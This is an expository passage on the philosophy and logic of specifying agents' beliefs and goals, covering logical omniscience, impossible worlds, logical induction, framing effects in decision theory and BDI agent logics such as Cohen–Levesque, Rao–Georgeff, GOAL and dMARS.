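This method goes further than Moore's because it doesn't explain accessibility in terms of what the agent knows. It defines accessibility as sameness of local state, which an engineer can read from the machine's design. Given the set of runs, the method defines a kind of knowledge without any mental vocabulary. This is knowledge only in a minimal sense, because a thermometer "knows" the temperature in the same way, and the robot may be unable to use what it knows.

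What the robot knows now depends on which global states we include. If we allow for sensor failure, we add a state g₅ in which Mike is home but the reading is 0. The robot then no longer knows at g₄ that the house is empty, because it can't distinguish g₄ from g₅. Neither the robot nor the house has changed at g₄; the designer has only decided that a failure is possible.

This gives some support to the charge that possible worlds reintroduce modality. Choosing whether to include g₅ means deciding whether to treat the failure as possible. We face the same kind of choice if we want the robot to have false beliefs. We could say that it believes whatever is true at every normal state with the same reading, but then we have to decide which states are normal. If we count g₅ as abnormal, the robot falsely believes at g₅ that the house is empty.

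The charge doesn't show that the specification contains modal vocabulary, because the finished document lists five states, or gives a program that generates them, and every formula about them is extensional. Some sets of worlds also don't depend on a judgment about possibility. We can list all combinations of "Mike is home" and "Mary is home" by writing down the four rows of a truth table.

The judgment becomes hard to avoid when an engineer compares the specification with a real sensor. If someone objects that g₅ is missing, pointing out that the sensor has never failed doesn't answer the objection, which is that it could. The designer might reply that the model includes every state consistent with a written list of laws about the sensor. Consistency is a relation between sentences, and even Quine accepted predicates of that kind. But the designer would then have to explain why a sentence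 on the list is a law and not just a true summary of what the sensor has done so far.

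## What if an agent believes only one of two necessarily equivalent claims?

Suppose someone asks a program whether the number N = 2,305,843,009,213,693,951 is prime. The program knows what a prime number is and has a procedure for testing N, but hasn't run it yet. N is prime, and because numbers couldn't have had different factors, "N is prime" is true in every possible world, as is "2 + 2 = 4". We would like to say that the program believes that 2 + 2 = 4 and has no opinion on whether N is prime.

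The possible-worlds account of belief rules this out. On that account, an agent believes whatever is true at every accessible world. Suppose that an agent believes some premises, and that they imply q:

1. Every premise is true at every accessible world.
2. No world makes all the premises true and q false.
3. So q is true at every accessible world, and the agent believes q.

The agent believes every logical truth, because a logical truth needs no premises. The agent also can't believe only one of two sentences that are true at the same worlds. Logicians call this logical omniscience. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) separates it into several principles, including closure under implication and closure under equivalence. This is useful because a repair can remove one principle and keep another.

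Our program therefore believes that N is prime before it has run its test. Adding worlds where arithmetic is different doesn't help if the program believes the usual axioms of arithmetic, because they imply that N is prime.

Treating agents as logically omniscient is harmless for some purposes. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* mentions computer security as a field where it isn't. Some codes are safe only because attackers can't factor large numbers, and all of these codes would count as broken in a model with omniscient attackers.

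Degrees of belief have the same problem. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 as an example. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. By the laws of probability, a claim is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

### Comparing how sentences are built

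Carnap's solution was intensional isomorphism. Two sentences are intensionally isomorphic if we can match their parts one to one, so that matched parts have the same intension and both sentences combine them in the same way. "7 > 3" and "2 + 5 > 3" are true in the same cases, but they aren't isomorphic, because "7 > 3" has nothing to match the plus sign. "N is prime" also has nothing to match the plus sign in "2 + 2 = 4", so on his account the program can believe "2 + 2 = 4" without believing "N is prime".

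The philosopher Benson Mates found a counterexample in 1950. It works with any pair of synonyms, such as "furze" and "gorse", two words for the same prickly shrub:

- Whoever believes that furze is prickly believes that furze is prickly.
- Whoever believes that furze is prickly believes that gorse is prickly.

These sentences are isomorphic, but some people doubt the second and nobody doubts the first. "Nobody doubts that" therefore forms a truth when put in front of the first and a falsehood when put in front of the second, so isomorphic sentences can't always replace each other. Church replied to Mates with an argument about "fortnight", which treats such doubts as doubts about words. But the philosopher Timothy Williamson (2026), in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, points out that a rational speaker can understand both "furze" and "gorse" by normal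 standards and still doubt that furze is gorse. To describe such a speaker's beliefs accurately, we would have to treat every difference in wording as a difference in belief, which would again make beliefs relations to sentences.

Church left open which rule determines when two expressions have the same sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considered one rule that keeps senses as distinct as possible and another that gives two expressions the same sense whenever their equality is logically valid. Under the second rule, all logical truths have the same sense, so the agent again believes all of them or none.

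Structured propositions also follow the form of the sentence, but they are built from the things the sentence is about. On this view, which goes back to Bertrand Russell, the proposition that N is prime consists of N and the property of being prime. The proposition that 2 + 2 = 4 has different constituents, so the program can believe one without the other. Names are still a problem, because "Cicero denounced Catiline" and "Tully denounced Catiline" express the same proposition, which contains the man himself and not his name.

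Structured propositions also need restrictions to stay consistent. Their defenders want to say that two propositions are the same only if the same operation builds them from the same constituents. Williamson argues that this leads to absurdity, as we can see with negation. Let Neg turn a proposition into its negation, and let DoubleNeg apply Neg twice:

DoubleNeg(p) = Neg(Neg(p))

Both sides are the same proposition, so by the principle they must have the same operations and the same inputs. Then p would be identical to Neg(p), and every proposition would be its own negation.

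Kit Fine (2026), in *Comments on Timothy Williamson's 'Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy'*, defends structured propositions against this argument. According to Williamson, Fine restricts the principle to basic operations, and DoubleNeg isn't basic. Williamson asks how we could tell which operations are basic. We can define "or" using "and" and "not", or define "and" using "or" and "not", and neither definition seems more fundamental. This is a serious question for someone who thinks propositions existed before we described them. A designer can stipulate which operations are basic, as with McCarthy's concepts, and may not mind Williamson's complaint that such propositions end up as "glorified sentences".

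The designer has to avoid another contradiction, the Russell–Myhill paradox. For every set of propositions, there seems to be a proposition that all its members are true. If different sets always gave different propositions, there would be at least as many propositions as sets of propositions, but Cantor proved that a collection always has more subsets than members. One way to avoid this is to allow such propositions only for sets that some formula in the language defines.

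### Listing what the agent has worked out

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed in 1988 to keep the possible worlds and add a set of sentences. At each world w, the set A(w) contains the sentences that the agent is aware of. The agent believes p at w if and only if:

- p is true at every world accessible from w, and
- p is in A(w).

We can put "2 + 2 = 4" in the awareness set A(w) from the start and leave "N is prime" out until the program finishes its test. "Awareness" is an odd word for this, because the program is aware of the question. The designer would have to read A(w) as the set of sentences the program has worked out. The definition puts no conditions on the set, so we can't use it to predict when "N is prime" will enter.

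Awareness sets also don't handle mistakes in arithmetic well. Suppose N is prime, but a faulty test leads the program to conclude that it isn't. "N is not prime" is false at every possible world, so it fails the upper condition if any world is accessible. If no world is accessible, every sentence meets the upper condition trivially, so the worlds rule nothing out and the program believes exactly what is in A(w).

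In 1994 Halpern, Moses and Vardi replaced the set with a procedure that returns "Yes", "No" or "?" when given a sentence. The agent knows p if the procedure returns "Yes" for p. This suits our program well, since its procedure returns "?" for N until the test is done, and a faulty procedure can return "Yes" for a false sentence. In Halpern and Pucella's formulation, the agent's knowledge depends only on these answers and not on any worlds. The approach is therefore close to the database models of belief, with a procedure in place of a stored list, and it shares their weakness, since the agent's answers need not be logically related to one another.

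### Worlds where the arithmetic goes wrong

In 1982, the logician Veikko Rantala developed a semantics that keeps Hintikka's rule for belief but adds impossible worlds, where the laws of logic can fail, to the possible ones. Each impossible world has a set of sentences, and a sentence is true there if and only if it is in the set. The set may contain both p and "not p", or neither.

We represent the program's lack of an opinion about whether N is prime by adding an accessible impossible world where "N is prime" is not true. We represent a program that wrongly believes that N is not prime by making only impossible worlds accessible and making "N is not prime" true in all of them.

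Halpern and Pucella found that the difference between awareness and impossible worlds becomes more important when we add probabilities. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the accessible worlds where it is true. If all these worlds are possible worlds, "N is prime" has probability 1, and an awareness set does nothing to change that. With an impossible world, we can give the program a probability of 1/3:

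| World | Weight | "2 + 2 = 4" | "N is prime" | "N is not prime" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₀ (possible) | 1/3 | true | true | false |
| w₁ (impossible) | 2/3 | true | false | true |

We could also have made both sentences about N true at w₁. Their probabilities would then have been 1 and 2/3, which add up to more than 1. Halpern and Pucella show that, without further conditions, probabilities only have to lie between 0 and 1. To specify an agent that hasn't tested N but doesn't contradict itself, a designer has to say which impossible worlds are allowed, and there is no standard answer. Williamson adds that impossible worlds break the rule that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts, because "p and q" can be true at such a world even if p isn't.

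### What a sentence is about

The philosopher Franz Berto, with Peter Hawke and others, has developed a more recent approach that distinguishes propositions by their topics. A proposition is a set of worlds paired with a topic. "Not p" has the same topic as p, while the topic of both "p and q" and "p or q" combines the topics of p and q. In a simple version, an agent believes p if p is true at every accessible world and the topic of p is part of what the agent can think about.

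This theory gives sensible results for agents that lack some concepts. If Pat believes that Mike and Mary are home, he believes that Mary is home, because the topic of the second belief is part of the topic of the first. But if Pat has never heard of prime numbers, he may believe that Mike is home without believing that Mike is home or N is prime. The theory also treats "Mike and Mary are home" and "Mary and Mike are home" as the same proposition, while a database of sentences would pointlessly distinguish them.

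"N is prime" and "2 + 2 = 4" have different topics, so they are different propositions, and a program without the concept of a prime number could believe the second without believing the first. But our program has the concept and is considering the question, so it meets the condition about topics. Since "N is prime" is also true at every accessible world, the theory implies that the program already believes it. Berto recognizes that lacking a concept is different from not having completed a deduction. A designer who uses topics to represent missing concepts still needs something else to represent unfinished deductions.

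### Prices for unproved sentences

The methods so far can record that a program hasn't worked something out, but they don't say what it should think in the meantime. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, quote, thought that any realistic agent must be uncertain about "the logically necessary consequences of its beliefs". Logical induction is a theory of how such an agent should assign probabilities to sentences. It uses an imaginary market:

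- A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
- Every day, the reasoner sets a price for each share. A price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%.
- A deductive process adds newly proved sentences to a list.
- Traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. Each trader is a program whose running time grows at most polynomially with the number of the day.

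Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares under every assignment of truth values that is consistent with the list so far, judging consistency only by truth functions such as "not" and "and". A trader exploits the market if its losses under these valuations never exceed some fixed amount but its gains have no upper limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader exploits its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can generate such prices for any deductive process.

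They call the assignments "worlds", although the assignments need not be logically consistent. Until the list settles whether N is prime, some worlds make "N is prime" false. These worlds are much like impossible worlds, but they must respect the truth functions and whatever the deductive process has proved.

An example in "Logical Induction" shows how its market treats logically equivalent sentences. Suppose p costs 40 cents and "not not p" costs 50 cents. A trader buys a tenth of a share in p for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share in "not not p" for 5 cents. The shares cancel out whether p is true or false, so the trader makes 1 cent without risk. If the trader always trades an amount equal to the price difference, its daily profit in dollars is the square of that difference. Unless the difference shrank toward zero, these profits would add up without limit, which a logical inductor doesn't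 allow. The two prices therefore converge, but they can differ on any particular day.

So the program can be certain that 2 + 2 = 4 while "N is prime" has a low price. About one in 42 numbers of N's size is prime, so 2 or 3 cents would be a reasonable starting price. Logical inductors learn frequencies like this for suitable sequences of sentences if no fast program can predict which sentences are true. Once the deductive process proves that N is prime, the price has to approach $1, because otherwise a trader could keep buying shares for less than they are worth.

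Logical inductors can also assign high prices to theorems before they are proved. If a fast program generates a sequence of theorems that are very hard to prove, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if its proof appears much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who, after checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims, could trust new ones before anyone had proved them.

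Since the sentences can be about the prices themselves, we can write one that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders profit by buying. Otherwise it is false and they profit by selling. The sentence resembles Montague's sentence about what an agent doesn't know. To avoid the problem, Garrabrant and colleagues require a trader's orders to change gradually as prices change, so between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) report in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that logical inductors can place strong trust in their own reasoning. Montague's and Thomason's agents, whose beliefs were all-or-nothing, couldn't safely do this for all sentences.

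The main drawback is that the guarantees apply only in the long run, so the theory doesn't determine what the program should believe about N today. The known algorithm is also very inefficient and doesn't choose which questions to work on, and its inventors call it "ultimately impractical". In the limit its probabilities obey all the usual laws, so equivalent sentences have equal probabilities and omniscience is still the ideal that the reasoner approaches.

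### Does the difference belong to what the agent believes?

Some philosophers think all these repairs change the wrong part of the theory. Robert Stalnaker held that the objects of belief are sets of worlds, and that apparent ignorance of mathematics is ignorance of which propositions sentences express. On his view, "N is prime" and "2 + 2 = 4" express the same proposition. The program believes that proposition but doesn't know that "N is prime" expresses it. What a sentence expresses is contingent, because its words could have meant something else, so "N is prime" can fail to express that proposition at some accessible worlds.

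But the program knows what "prime" means and how to read a numeral. That knowledge implies that "N is prime" expresses a truth, so an agent that believes all the consequences of its beliefs would know that too. Stalnaker could answer that an agent may have several separate bodies of belief that it has not combined. The program's test would then combine beliefs it already has. This is a plausible description of computing, but to predict the program's answer, we would have to say which of its beliefs it has combined.

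Williamson also takes the objects of belief to be sets of worlds, and attributes the other differences to the ways an agent represents a proposition, which he calls guises. A guise may be a sentence or a visual image. For example, someone may be more than 90% confident in a proposition under the guise of "George Orwell wrote *1984*", but less than 10% confident in it under the guise of "Eric Blair wrote *1984*", though Blair was Orwell. Williamson denies that the person simply has both degrees of confidence in the proposition, since no proposition can have two probabilities. He compares guises to the correction terms scientists use when they know a simple model makes predictable errors.

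Williamson has a good reason for wanting a simple model. Probability theory and the logic of knowledge both use sets of worlds, so we can combine them easily, and also compare what a camera shows with what a sentence means. In *Epistemological Consequences of Frege Puzzles*, he concedes that such models "obliterate cognitively significant differences for the sake of mathematical simplicity and power", but he thinks we would lose that power if we gave every proposition a separate probability under each of its infinitely many guises. Logical induction assigns probabilities to sentences and still has a rich mathematical theory, so the loss isn't total. But the known algorithm for it is impractical, which gives his worry some support.

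Williamson's other argument is that hyperintensional theories overfit. A scientist overfits by adding parameters to a model until it matches every data point, including the wrong ones. Williamson thinks that our judgments about who believes what contain many such errors, because we rely on a quick rule: people believe what they would sincerely assent to, and don't believe what they wouldn't. The rule fails in an example from Saul Kripke. Pierre assents to "Londres est jolie". He later moves to London, without realizing that it is the city he calls "Londres", and refuses to assent to "London is pretty". By the quick rule, Pierre both believes and doesn't believe that London is pretty. Williamson (2025) similarly charges that hyperintensional theories of essence overfit "dodgy data".

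Fine disputes that the charge applies to his truthmaker semantics, which gives each sentence a set of states that make it true and another set that make it false. Williamson objects that choosing these sets separately adds a degree of freedom, since someone who learns what would make a sentence true can normally tell what would make it false. Fine answers that a fixed relation of exclusion between states can determine what makes a basic sentence false. For example, a patch's being red exactly excludes its being green, but its being red and round doesn't, because the shape is irrelevant. Fine compares this relation to the set of possible worlds, which Williamson also takes as fixed. Williamson replies that if we don't know what the exclusion relation is, theorists can still adjust their hypotheses about it to fit the data.

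In *A Granular Synthesis*, Jago argues for an intermediate position, on which propositions are finer than sets of possible worlds but coarser than those that impossible worlds allow. Defenders of finer propositions can add that a theory may underfit by ignoring good data to stay simple. The judgment that "2 + 2 = 4" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" are different claims persists on reflection, unlike many errors.

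The overfitting charge is strongest when it concerns the English word "believes", where the data are people's judgments about odd cases. It is much weaker against a specification of our program, because anyone can observe that the program answers "Yes" to one question and "?" to another. Williamson accepts such differences and explains them with guises. But a designer who wants to predict the program's answers has to include the guises in the specification, perhaps with a predicate that relates the program to a set of worlds and a sentence. The predictions are the same whether or not we count the sentence as part of what the program believes.

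### Operators that can tell equivalents apart

All the repairs have models in ordinary set theory. An awareness structure adds a set of sentences to each world, and an impossible world is a point with a set of sentences. We can represent structured propositions as nested lists and topic-sensitive ones as pairs. A logical inductor is a sequence of functions from sentences to numbers. A designer can describe any of these in an extensional language by naming the sentences or propositions involved, so an agent's fine-grained beliefs don't by themselves require intensional vocabulary.

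The ordinary modal operators can't describe such beliefs, because their accessibility semantics can't separate sentences that are true at the same worlds. A designer can keep the operator's grammar and interpret it with awareness sets or impossible worlds, but then loses the laws that made modal logic useful. Halpern and Pucella review a proof that, for any finite set of sentences, each of these methods has a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences, provided we don't require any possible world to be accessible. So no special laws of knowledge hold in all such models, not even that someone who knows "p and q" knows p. A designer who wants such a law has to add a condition on the sets of sentences, and can state that condition in extensional terms.

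## Do goals need more than a ranking of outcomes?

Economists usually specify what an agent wants by listing the possible outcomes and giving each one a number, called its utility, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Many AI researchers do the same. Bridewell, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems*, describes how the field replaced explicit beliefs and intentions with probability distributions, learned policies and a standard of optimal choice. A list of outcomes and utilities contains no intensional contexts. If it records everything a designer needs to know about an agent's goals, the designer can do without operators such as "wants that" and "intends that".

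### Sloops, unicorns and griffins

The paper in which Quine introduced Ralph begins with hunting and wanting. He gave "I want a sloop" two readings:

- ∃x(x is a sloop ∧ I wish that I have x)
- I wish that ∃x(x is a sloop ∧ I have x)

The upper formula is about a particular boat, while the lower one fits someone who would be happy with any sloop. Quine later rewrote the upper formula with a three-place predicate, as he did for Ralph. Romance languages can mark the difference with the mood of a verb. In Quine's Spanish example, a person may be looking for a particular talking dog ("un perro que habla") or for any dog that talks ("un perro que hable").

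"Ctesias is hunting unicorns" can't be about a particular unicorn, because there are none. It also can't relate Ctesias to the set of unicorns, because that set is empty and so is the same as the set of griffins. Quine added that the same problem would arise for nonempty sets, such as the set of creatures with hearts, which is also the set of creatures with kidneys.

A utility function handles these cases by assigning numbers to outcomes that may never happen. Suppose the *Petrel* and the *Wren* are sloops. Someone who wants any sloop gives utility 1 to owning either boat and 0 to owning neither. Someone who wants the *Petrel* in particular gives 0 to owning only the *Wren*. Ctesias gives 1 to finding a unicorn and 0 to finding a griffin or nothing, while a griffin hunter gives 1 to finding a griffin and 0 to the rest. Neither hunter will find anything, but their utility functions differ.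 Their goals differ in the set of possible cases that would satisfy each, which is an intension in Carnap's sense, but the function that records this difference is an ordinary extensional object.

A utility function over possible outcomes can't distinguish people who pursue different impossible goals. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes tried to construct, with ruler and compass, a square with the same area as a given circle. Someone else might try to find the largest prime number. No possible outcome satisfies either goal, so the function treats them the same way. As with belief, a designer who needs this distinction has to add impossible cases or describe the goal with a sentence.

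### What preferences are about

Agents choose acts, and they often can't be sure what outcome an act will have. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard treatment of this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten:

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
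| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

Savage called the columns states. An act is then a function that takes a state and returns an outcome, and its expected utility is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by the probability of each state:

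EU(act) = Σ P(state) × u(act(state))

This calculation needs more than a ranking of outcomes. Suppose the egg is good with probability 0.9, and the cook assigns 10 to a six-egg omelet, 9 to a six-egg omelet with a saucer to wash, 7 to a five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash, and 0 to no omelet. The bowl has an expected utility of 9.0 and the saucer 8.8, so the cook should use the bowl. If having no omelet is worth −10 instead of 0, the ranking of outcomes stays the same, but the bowl drops to 8.0 and the saucer becomes the better choice. Savage proved that a ranking of *acts*, if it meets certain conditions, determines the cook's probabilities, and also the utilities up to the choice of a zero point and a unit.

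The proof requires the cook to rank every function from states to outcomes, including an imaginary act that produces a six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided such acts in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by making preferences about propositions. On his theory, "I break the egg into the bowl", "The egg is rotten" and "I have a six-egg omelet" are all propositions that an agent can value. The value of a proposition A is the average utility of the worlds where it is true, weighted by their probability given A:

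V(A) = Σ P(world | A) × u(world)

Jeffrey's theory is closer to the grammar of "wants that". Its drawback is that V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be, which can differ from how good the effects of A would be. The news that you have an appointment with a cancer specialist is unwelcome, but canceling the appointment won't make you healthy.

Neither Savage's theory nor Jeffrey's needs a modal operator. Savage's acts are functions from states to outcomes, so two acts with the same outcome in every state are the same act, and the cook can't prefer one to the other. Jeffrey's propositions behave like sets of worlds, so sentences that are true at the same worlds have the same value. Both theories therefore rule out preferences that depend on how someone describes an option.

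### Six hundred lives

People do have such preferences. In a problem that Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave to students in class, a disease is expected to kill 600 people and the respondent chooses between two programs to combat it. One group read about lives saved and another group about deaths:

| Wording | Certain program | Risky program | Chose the certain program |
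|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 that all 600 die | 22% |

The two versions offer the same programs. If u(n) is the utility of n survivors, the certain program is worth u(200) in both versions, and the risky one is worth ⅓u(600) + ⅔u(0). A cautious person may prefer the certain program and a bold person may prefer the risky one, but any function u ranks the two programs the same way in both versions. Nobody answered both versions, so the experiment didn't show that any particular person was inconsistent. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have switched from the certain program to the risky one when the wording changed.

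Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch by proposing that people value outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point and tend to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. Alternatively, some respondents may have taken "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200". The programs would then really differ, though respondents were told the estimates were exact.

In a 1981 lecture, *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, the economist Kenneth Arrow connected such results with logic by naming extensionality as a basic element of rational choice. An agent's choice should depend on which options are available, not on how they are described. For example, if a consumer's income and all prices double, the consumer can afford the same goods as before, so economists assume that the choice will stay the same. Arrow reported a medical case where this kind of assumption failed. Among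 physicians who read the chances of surviving two cancer treatments, 84% preferred surgery to radiation, compared with only 50% of those who read the same figures as chances of dying.

Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call the same principle invariance. They apply it to descriptions that the decision maker would recognize, on reflection, as describing the same problem. This makes the economists' extensionality weaker than the logicians' substitution test. Pat may want to dial Mike's number but not Mary's because he doesn't know that the numbers are the same. He fails the logicians' test, but he isn't irrational, and a utility function can represent his preferences because it covers outcomes where the numbers differ. But if 600 people are at risk, "200 survive" and "400 die" are true in exactly the same possible cases. A preference for one over the other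 is hyperintensional, and the standard theory can't represent it.

Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people violate invariance but that no theory of rational choice should allow it. Bermúdez (2022), in *Against extensionality*, accepts this verdict for the disease problem, where people typically change their answers once someone points out the equivalence. But he argues that it can be rational to value one outcome differently under two descriptions while knowing that it is one outcome. His main example is Agamemnon, whose fleet can't sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis:

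- Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people.
- He prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter.

In an example from Bermúdez, Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his people, and prefers failing his people to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis's will is murdering his daughter. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. Each description of the act brings out reasons that the other hides, and he thinks someone who has to make a complicated decision should be sensitive to all of them.

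He also argues that framing can help with self-control. In an experiment by Walter Mischel and Nancy Baker, children could have a small treat at once or wait for a larger one. Those who thought of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds and of pretzels as little brown logs waited 13 minutes on average, compared with 5 for those who thought about how good the treats would taste. Similarly, an adult could describe a future reward to herself as having resisted temptation, and so come to prefer it to the temptation. The experiment is good evidence that descriptions influence choice and that people can make use of them, but it doesn't settle whether the resulting preferences are rational.

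Lau replies in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle* that Agamemnon's preferences hold only other things being equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea may still choose tea over an expensive, watery coffee. Weisel and Zultan (2022) similarly object in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives* that Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. This seems right if we want to know what Agamemnon will do, because he has only two options and we can't tell from the two quoted preferences which he will choose. A designer who gave a robot such preferences would have to add a rule for combining them.

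Lau also argues that we can keep extensionality by treating the frame as part of what the agent chooses. For instance, some projects may succeed only if we approach them with the right attitude, so the option is the project together with the attitude. This works when the attitude changes what happens, but Iphigenia dies regardless of how her father thinks about the sacrifice.

Even if Bermúdez is right, a specification doesn't need an intensional context. A designer can assign utilities to pairs of an outcome and a description, u(o, d), much as McCarthy made a concept of a number the object of Pat's knowledge. This adds descriptions to the things that have utilities, but if o₁ and o₂ are the same outcome, u(o₁, d) and u(o₂, d) are still equal.

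### Wanting a filling and expecting pain

Effects that an agent foresees but doesn't aim at pose a different challenge. In Bridewell's example, someone reaches for a book and knocks over a cup of coffee with the same movement. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional only under some descriptions. This movement was intentional under the description "reaching for the book" but not under "knocking over the cup", so "intentionally" fails the substitution test.

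The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that intentions are commitments to partial plans, and that we can't reduce them to beliefs and desires. AI researchers responded with belief-desire-intention logics, which have operators for what an agent wants and intends as well as what it believes. The obvious semantics for goals follows the one for belief, so GOAL(p) is true if p is true at every world compatible with the agent's goals.

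Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, developed one of the first such logics. In it, every goal world is also a belief world, because a realistic agent doesn't choose worlds it considers impossible. Now suppose that a patient wants to have a tooth filled (f) and believes that this will hurt (p):

1. f is true at every goal world, because the filling is her goal.
2. f → p is true at every belief world, because she believes it.
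3. Every goal world is a belief world, so f → p is true at every goal world.
4. So p is true at every goal world, and pain is one of her goals.

By the same reasoning, everything she believes is one of her goals, including that the sun will rise tomorrow.

Cohen and Levesque accepted this result for goals but not for intentions. They defined an intention as a kind of persistent goal, which the agent keeps until she believes she has achieved it or can't. If the dentist offers the patient an anesthetic, she will drop the "goal" of pain at once, though she has felt no pain and still could. Pain was therefore never a persistent goal, and she didn't intend it. This answer fits the case only because her beliefs can change. If she were certain at all times that fillings and pain always come together, she would drop both goals under the same conditions, and the definition would count her as intending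 the pain.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, wanted an answer that works however firm the belief is. They made intention a basic operator alongside belief and goal, and changed how belief worlds relate to goal worlds. Each world is a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent. For every belief world, there must be a goal world that is the same tree with some branches removed. This ensures that the agent believes she can achieve her goals. But there may be other goal worlds that don't come from any belief world.

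The patient's belief world has one branch where she goes to the dentist and feels pain, and another where she stays at home. One goal world keeps only the dentist branch. We can add a second goal world in which she has a painless filling. She gets the filling in both goal worlds but feels pain only in the first, so the filling is a goal and the pain is not.

The formalism allows a designer to include the painless world but doesn't require it. If the designer leaves it out, pain becomes a goal again. So a designer can use the logic to record that the patient doesn't want the pain, but has to know this already. Some unwanted consequences also remain. The patient still has every logical truth as a goal, and if she has the goals f and f → p, she has the goal p.

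A utility function gives a reason for including the painless world. Suppose that the patient assigns these utilities:

| | No pain | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| Tooth filled | 8 | 5 |
| Tooth not filled | 0 | −3 |

She believes the only possible outcomes are a painful filling (5) and neither filling nor pain (0), so she goes to the dentist. In each row she prefers the outcome without pain, and she would like a painless filling best. The table thus separates her attitude to the filling from her attitude to the pain, even though she expects the filling to hurt.

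To determine whether the patient wants pain, we have to compare outcomes that differ only in pain, including ones she considers impossible. A natural definition using Jeffrey's theory, that an agent wants p if V(p) is greater than V(not p), gives the wrong answer. The patient is sure that she will feel pain only if she has the filling, so V(pain) is 5 and V(no pain) is 0. By this definition she wants pain, because the news that she will be in pain means that her tooth will be filled.

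An intention also lasts over time, which a preference need not do. Rao and Georgeff distinguish agents by how they give up intentions. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it believes success is no longer possible, and an open-minded one gives up if the intention is no longer among its goals. Bridewell explains that such commitments are useful because once you intend to buy bread, for example, you can plan to have a sandwich tomorrow. An agent that could instantly recompute the best plan at every moment would have less use for them. Real agents can't do this, so their specification has to include a rule for when to reconsider, which the utility function doesn't provide.

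### Goals as entries in a program

In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues point out that belief-desire-intention logics, which were meant to describe programs, treated a goal as a state to bring about, while agent programming languages treated it as a sequence of actions to perform. They designed the language GOAL to bring the two together.

A GOAL agent has two sets of sentences, a belief base Σ and a goal base Γ. Its operators B ("the agent believes that") and G ("the agent has the goal that") have short definitions:

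- Bφ is true if Σ logically implies φ.
- Gφ is true if φ is in Γ.

A goal must be consistent, and the agent must not believe that the goal has already been achieved. If a goal logically implies another sentence that meets these two conditions, that sentence is a goal too. The goal of having a tooth filled doesn't make pain a goal, because "if my tooth is filled, it will hurt" is a belief and not a logical truth.

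GOAL also lets an agent have the goals of being at home and of being at the movies without having the goal of being in both places at once. Rao and Georgeff's goal worlds can't represent this, because each world would have to satisfy both goals. GOAL still has other odd consequences. If the patient has the goal that her tooth is filled, she also has the goal that her tooth is filled or her house burns down, as long as she doesn't already believe that one or the other is true. And if two sentences are logically equivalent, either both are goals or neither is.

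GOAL keeps the grammar of modal logic, but its operators abbreviate statements about which sentences are in a set and what they imply. *A Formal Specification of dMARS* (d'Inverno, Kinny and colleagues, 1998) uses no modal operators at all. dMARS was a system for building agents, and its predecessors had industrial uses such as diagnosing faults on the space shuttle. The specification is written in Z, a notation for describing software with set theory and first-order logic.

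In the specification, a belief is a simple sentence without variables, or the negation of one. A goal has the form achieve(φ), to make φ true, or query(φ), to find out whether φ is true. D'Inverno and colleagues introduce "achieve" and "query" as modal connectives, but in Z they are functions that build a piece of data from a formula, like McCarthy's functions for concepts. An intention is a sequence of plans in progress. For example, a plan for making tea might start when the agent is thirsty and has tea bags. Its steps include the goal of getting boiling water and the actions of adding the tea bag and water to the cup.

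If the agent believes that boiling water will steam up the window, this belief appears in neither its goals nor its plans, so the agent has no goal of steaming up the window. The patient's case works the same way:

| Specification | What a goal is | Is the expected pain a goal? | Are logical consequences of goals also goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Levesque | truth at all goal worlds, which are all belief worlds | yes, but she need not intend it | yes |
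| Rao and Georgeff | truth at all goal worlds, some of which may not come from belief worlds | no, if the designer adds a painless world | yes |
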